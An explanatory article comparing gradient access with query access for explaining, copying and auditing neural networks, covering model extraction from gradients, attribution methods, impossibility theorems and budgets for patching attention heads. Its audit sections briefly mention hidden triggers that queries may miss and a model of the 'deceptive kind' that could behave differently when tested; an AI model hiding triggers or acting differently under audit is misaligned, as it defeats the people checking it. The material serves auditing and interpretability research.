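Anyone with unlimited queries to a model and exact outputs can estimate the derivative of the output with respect to any input, so gradient access mainly saves computation and adds precision. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Computing all 150,528 derivatives for a 224 by 224 colour photograph therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, while estimating them from outputs takes 150,529 forward passes.

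### How much a gradient query reveals

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured the value of gradients by counting the queries needed to copy a hidden model. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient query is enough to copy it. Copying it from outputs alone takes about one query per weight.

They then considered a network with d inputs and one layer of h ReLUs:

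f(x) = Σ wᵢ × ReLU(Aᵢ · x), for i = 1 to h

Aᵢ is the list of weights going into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight coming out. If no unit's list is a combination of the others, their algorithm recovers the function exactly, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Up to a constant factor, it needs this many queries:

- h × log(h/δ) with gradients
- d × h × log(h/δ) with outputs alone

The number of gradient queries does not depend on the number of inputs, d. The number of output queries has an extra factor of d, which is unavoidable because the network has dh + h weights and each output is only one number.

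The algorithm works because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, the gradient of f = 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is (3, 3) where only the x₁ + x₂ unit is on and (1, 5) where both units are on. The difference, (−2, 2), is −2 times (1, −1), the weights of the x₁ − x₂ unit. The algorithm finds these jumps by binary search along a random line, then uses 2h more outputs to work out which side of each jump has the unit on.

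Milli and colleagues trained copies of models to match either the outputs alone or both the outputs and gradients. For a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 output queries. On small colour photographs, the same design needed 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy VGG11. The advantage seems to shrink as models become more complex, although all these models are small by current standards.

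Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad worked as well as raw ones for copying a model. A company that offers gradient explanations to the public could therefore be letting others copy its model, which is a reason to refuse outside auditors this kind of access.

A network can be copied even when its gradients are withheld. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) describes how to recover two- and three-layer ReLU networks exactly from their outputs, under mild conditions and using polynomially many queries. Queries can therefore provide the same information as gradients, at least for small networks with exact outputs.

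### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The simplest estimate of the slope divides the change in the output by a small step in one feature. The step must be small enough that the slope hardly changes along it, but large enough that the output changes by much more than the rounding error. Suppose f = x² at x = 4, where the slope is 8, and the model's interface rounds outputs to four decimal places.

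| Step | Error from curvature | Largest error from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Even with the best step size here, 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.02. A backward pass has no step size to choose, and its rounding errors are usually far smaller.

Another approach changes all the features at once. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the whole input and scores each feature with the likelihood-ratio estimate, the average of output × noise / σ² from the earlier rounding example. A feature's estimate is positive if the output tends to be higher when the noise raises that feature. Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average, the estimate equals SmoothGrad's score for the same noise.

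Every query contributes to every feature's score, but the changes to the other features add random error. In a linear model with d features that each have a slope of 1, the typical error after n queries is √((d + 1)/n) if f(x) is first subtracted from each output. The table shows how many queries each approach needs in this model, with a typical error of 0.1 for the noise method.

| Features | One feature at a time | Random noise on all features |
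|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 100,100 |
| 150,528 | 150,529 | 15,052,900 |

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the error by adding noise to one randomly chosen rectangle of the image at a time. This would not help in the linear example, because a rectangle covering a tenth of the pixels removes about nine tenths of the interference, but each pixel is then perturbed in only a tenth of the queries. It may work better on real networks, where noise over the whole image can disrupt the output in ways a linear model can't capture.

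A more dependable way to save queries is to test fewer features. Dividing the photograph into 64 regions and changing the brightness of each region as a whole takes 65 queries, but the result doesn't distinguish between pixels in the same region.

### Where gradients and queries give the same explanation

Some gradient and perturbation methods estimate the same quantity. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME queries the model on noisy copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. They prove that with enough copies, and the same normally distributed noise, both methods converge to:

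score of feature i = covariance of aᵢ and f(a) / σ²

For f = x³ at x = 1, both methods give 3.75 when the noise added to the input has standard deviation σ = 0.5. The plain gradient is 3, because it leaves out the steeper slopes nearby.

Agarwal and colleagues prove upper limits on the number of perturbed copies of the input that each method needs for a fixed accuracy. With d input features, the limit grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d × log d for C-LIME. Real models may need far fewer copies, but C-LIME still needs at least d + 1 model outputs to fit d slopes and an intercept.

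On three datasets with at most 15 features, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave similar explanations after about 100 noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad converged faster, but each of its copies also needs a backward pass, so gradient access saves little computation when there are so few features. With 150,528 features, C-LIME would need more than 150,000 queries just to fit its linear model.

### Explanations as local approximations

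*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to eight methods. It shows that each one fits a linear model to the network over a set of changed inputs, called a neighbourhood. Some methods match the network's outputs and others match its slopes.

| Method | Changes in the neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
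| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scaling all features down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling all features between zero and their real values | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Removing one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Removing groups of features, weighted differently by each method | Outputs |

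KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression. The framework does not cover Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the network is as simple as the model that approximates it. A linear explanation may fit well in one neighbourhood, but there is another where its largest error is at least as large as the largest error of the best single linear model for the whole function. In the earlier x² example, no single slope fits both tiny changes and removal.

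Researchers tested this on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They changed the features that each method rated least important and recorded how far the output moved. When they set the features to zero, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. In each test, the best methods were those whose neighbourhoods contained changes similar to the ones being tested.

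This also explains why disagreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME because, on a linear model, these methods recover the weights w, while occlusion gives w multiplied by the input. That is a good reason if the user wants the weights, but w times the input is the right answer for a user who wants to know the effect of removing a feature, as in the investment example.

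They also point out that removal can miss a feature's effect. For f = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 both at the input and after setting x to zero, but it reaches 1 halfway between. Occlusion therefore gives x a score of zero, though the sweep test would reveal the curve.

### What a score cannot tell you about nearby changes

People often take a positive score to mean that raising a feature will raise the output, or a zero score to mean that the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some common methods these conclusions can be no better than guesses. It cites a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

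The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the total change in output. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient and occlusion are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

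The theorem also makes two assumptions about the question and the model:

- The user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a range around its real value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

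Under these assumptions, any score can occur with any local behaviour, so a test based only on the score cannot reliably distinguish a rising model from a falling one. In the worst case, the test is no more likely to label a falling model "falling" than to give a rising model that label.

Two single-feature models illustrate the proof. The input is x = 2, the baseline is 0, and each model's output is linear between the points in the table.

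| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces both scores to be 1, although raising x increases A's output and decreases B's. The gradient distinguishes the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the correct answer to this kind of question if the change is small enough. Occlusion also gives both models a score of 1. Perturbation therefore doesn't help if it measures a different change from the one in the question.

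Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The result is narrower, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements. The theorem also doesn't invalidate other uses of these two methods. In the example, a score of 1 equals the effect of setting x to zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem can also affect models produced by ordinary training. In a simple family of curves, they show that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether scores predicted the effect of moving one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted it about as well as guessing in almost every case.

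The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The image test changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel probably has very little effect, so the result does not show that the methods fail for whole regions.

Direct queries avoid the problem because they measure the behaviour itself. In the example, querying each model once at x = 2.1 returns 1.1 for model A and 0.9 for model B.

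Querying a limited number of points requires an assumption about what happens between them. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of x, and the user wants to detect any change of 0.05 or more from the starting output as x rises by 1. Twenty evenly spaced queries are enough, because one of them must be within 0.025 in x of the point where the output has changed most, and the output at that query must differ from the starting output by at least 0.025. Without a limit on the rate of change, the queries could miss a narrow spike between two points.

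The number of queries needed rises exponentially when features can vary together. For ten features and the same limit on the rate of change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features changes the output by more than 1 per cent, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

Gradients also need assumptions about the model to be informative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows the plausible models to a less complex set. By that standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable.

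### A decision procedure

1. **State the change to be predicted.** Specify the feature or component, its replacement value, whether it changes alone or with others, and the output to measure. "Which heads matter?" is too vague. "How far does the logit for 'Spain' fall when one head's output comes from the Beijing prompt?" has a measurable answer.
2. **Count the runs.** Multiply the number of candidates by the number of inputs. If the budget covers every run, measure every effect directly. If the question is about very small changes, use the gradient.
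3. **Test the gradient on a sample.** If there are too many candidates to measure, compute gradient scores for all of them. Then carry out the real perturbation for the highest-scoring candidates and for a random selection of the others.
4. **Choose according to the result.** The table gives the main cases.

| Agreement in the sample | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The scores match the true effects in size and order | Use gradient scores for candidates that nobody has measured |
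| Only the order matches | Use the gradient to choose candidates, but report measured effects |
| Neither matches | Correct the gradient and test again, or perturb every candidate on fewer inputs |

The randomly selected candidates need a separate comparison, because high-scoring candidates are not typical. Most random candidates will have tiny effects, so even a good gradient may correlate poorly with their measured effects. A more useful check than correlation is whether any error is larger than the smallest effect that would change the conclusion.

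If features are likely to be redundant, step 1 should change a group of them together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot describe some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can.

### A budget for 1,024 attention heads

Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of patching each of a model's 1,024 attention heads over 100 pairs of prompts. Patching every head takes 102,400 runs. The researcher could instead use gradients to choose which heads to patch, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, and check some of the rejected heads. The table counts a backward pass as two forward runs.

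| Step | Calculation | Forward runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores for all heads | 100 × (2 + 2) | 400 |
| Patch the 50 highest-scoring heads | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Patch 50 random heads from the other 974 | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 10,400 |

This takes about a tenth of the compute needed to patch every head. The 50 random heads show how accurate the gradient is for a typical low-scoring head, but they are unlikely to include an important head that the gradient missed if there are only a few.

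| Important heads among the other 974 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 30 | 80% |
| 56 | 95% |

If none of the 50 heads is important, the researcher can rule out 56 or more missed heads with 95 per cent confidence. If there were only one missed head, the sample would not include it 19 times out of 20. The researcher could instead use part of the sample to test heads with a high reliability score, since their gradient estimates are more likely to be wrong. Those heads would need to be counted separately, because the figures above apply only to a random sample.

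Patching all 974 remaining heads together takes only 100 more runs. A large effect would show that heads outside the top 50 also matter. A small effect would suggest that they don't, but wouldn't prove it, because effects in opposite directions can cancel and the top 50 heads may compensate for the loss.

Gradient access is not essential at this scale. A researcher with only intervention access could patch every head on five pairs of prompts, which takes 5,120 runs, and then patch the best 50 on the other 95 pairs, which takes 4,750. Collecting the activations takes another 200 ordinary runs, for a total of 10,070. The initial ranking would contain no gradient error but would be noisier. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, its average over five pairs has a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.03 over 100 pairs. The initial ranking could also exclude a head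 that matters only on unusual prompts.

Gradients become much more useful as the number of components grows. With 100,000 neurons instead of 1,024 heads, patching each one on five pairs takes 500,000 runs, while the gradient screen still takes 400.

### With query access only

An auditor with only query access can answer many questions about inputs, but not about internal components.

| Question | What queries can show |
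|---|---|
| Does this decision change if the applicant's age changes? | Yes or no, in two queries |
| Which words in a 200-word prompt matter on their own? | The effect of deleting each word, in 201 queries |
| Can one word stand in for another? | The answer for chosen pairs, but all pairs take 19,900 more queries |
| Which attention head carries the name of the city? | No answer without intervention access |
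| Does any untested input trigger different behaviour? | An example if the auditor happens to find one, but no guarantee otherwise |

Networks with different internal weights can give identical outputs for every input, so queries alone can't answer questions about particular heads or neurons. Finding a hidden trigger with queries is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion three-word phrases that could be the trigger. Gradients could suggest where to look, but they might also miss the trigger if the model's output is flat around the inputs where they are computed.

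Queries can also find a small set of features that is enough to produce an answer. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for such sets of image regions. With 64 regions, a search that tests every remaining region before adding the best one takes 2,080 runs. Their method, TRACE, instead tries many random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. The user sets the number of runs in advance.

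They applied it to cases where models that accept images and text had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. A single mask corrected 94.44 per cent of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00 per cent from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. This is good evidence that the masks can change the answers, but weaker evidence about what originally caused each error, because the search tries many masks and chooses them by their effect on the output.

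TRACE needs the probability of the answer, which some commercial interfaces do not provide. An auditor who receives only text can estimate a probability by repeating the query. Distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.45 by two standard errors takes about 800 repetitions of each prompt. Testing every word of a 200-word prompt this way takes about 160,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much the meaning of the answer changes, and they used their method to explain an answer from GPT-Vision. The result then also depends on how well the chosen measure captures meaning.

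An auditor can also use queries to check a developer's gradient explanation. The developer first sends scores for a set of records, and the auditor then chooses which features to change, so the developer can't adjust the scores to fit the test. Testing 50 features on each of 20 records takes 1,020 queries. The replacement values should be realistic, in case the model is the deceptive kind described earlier.
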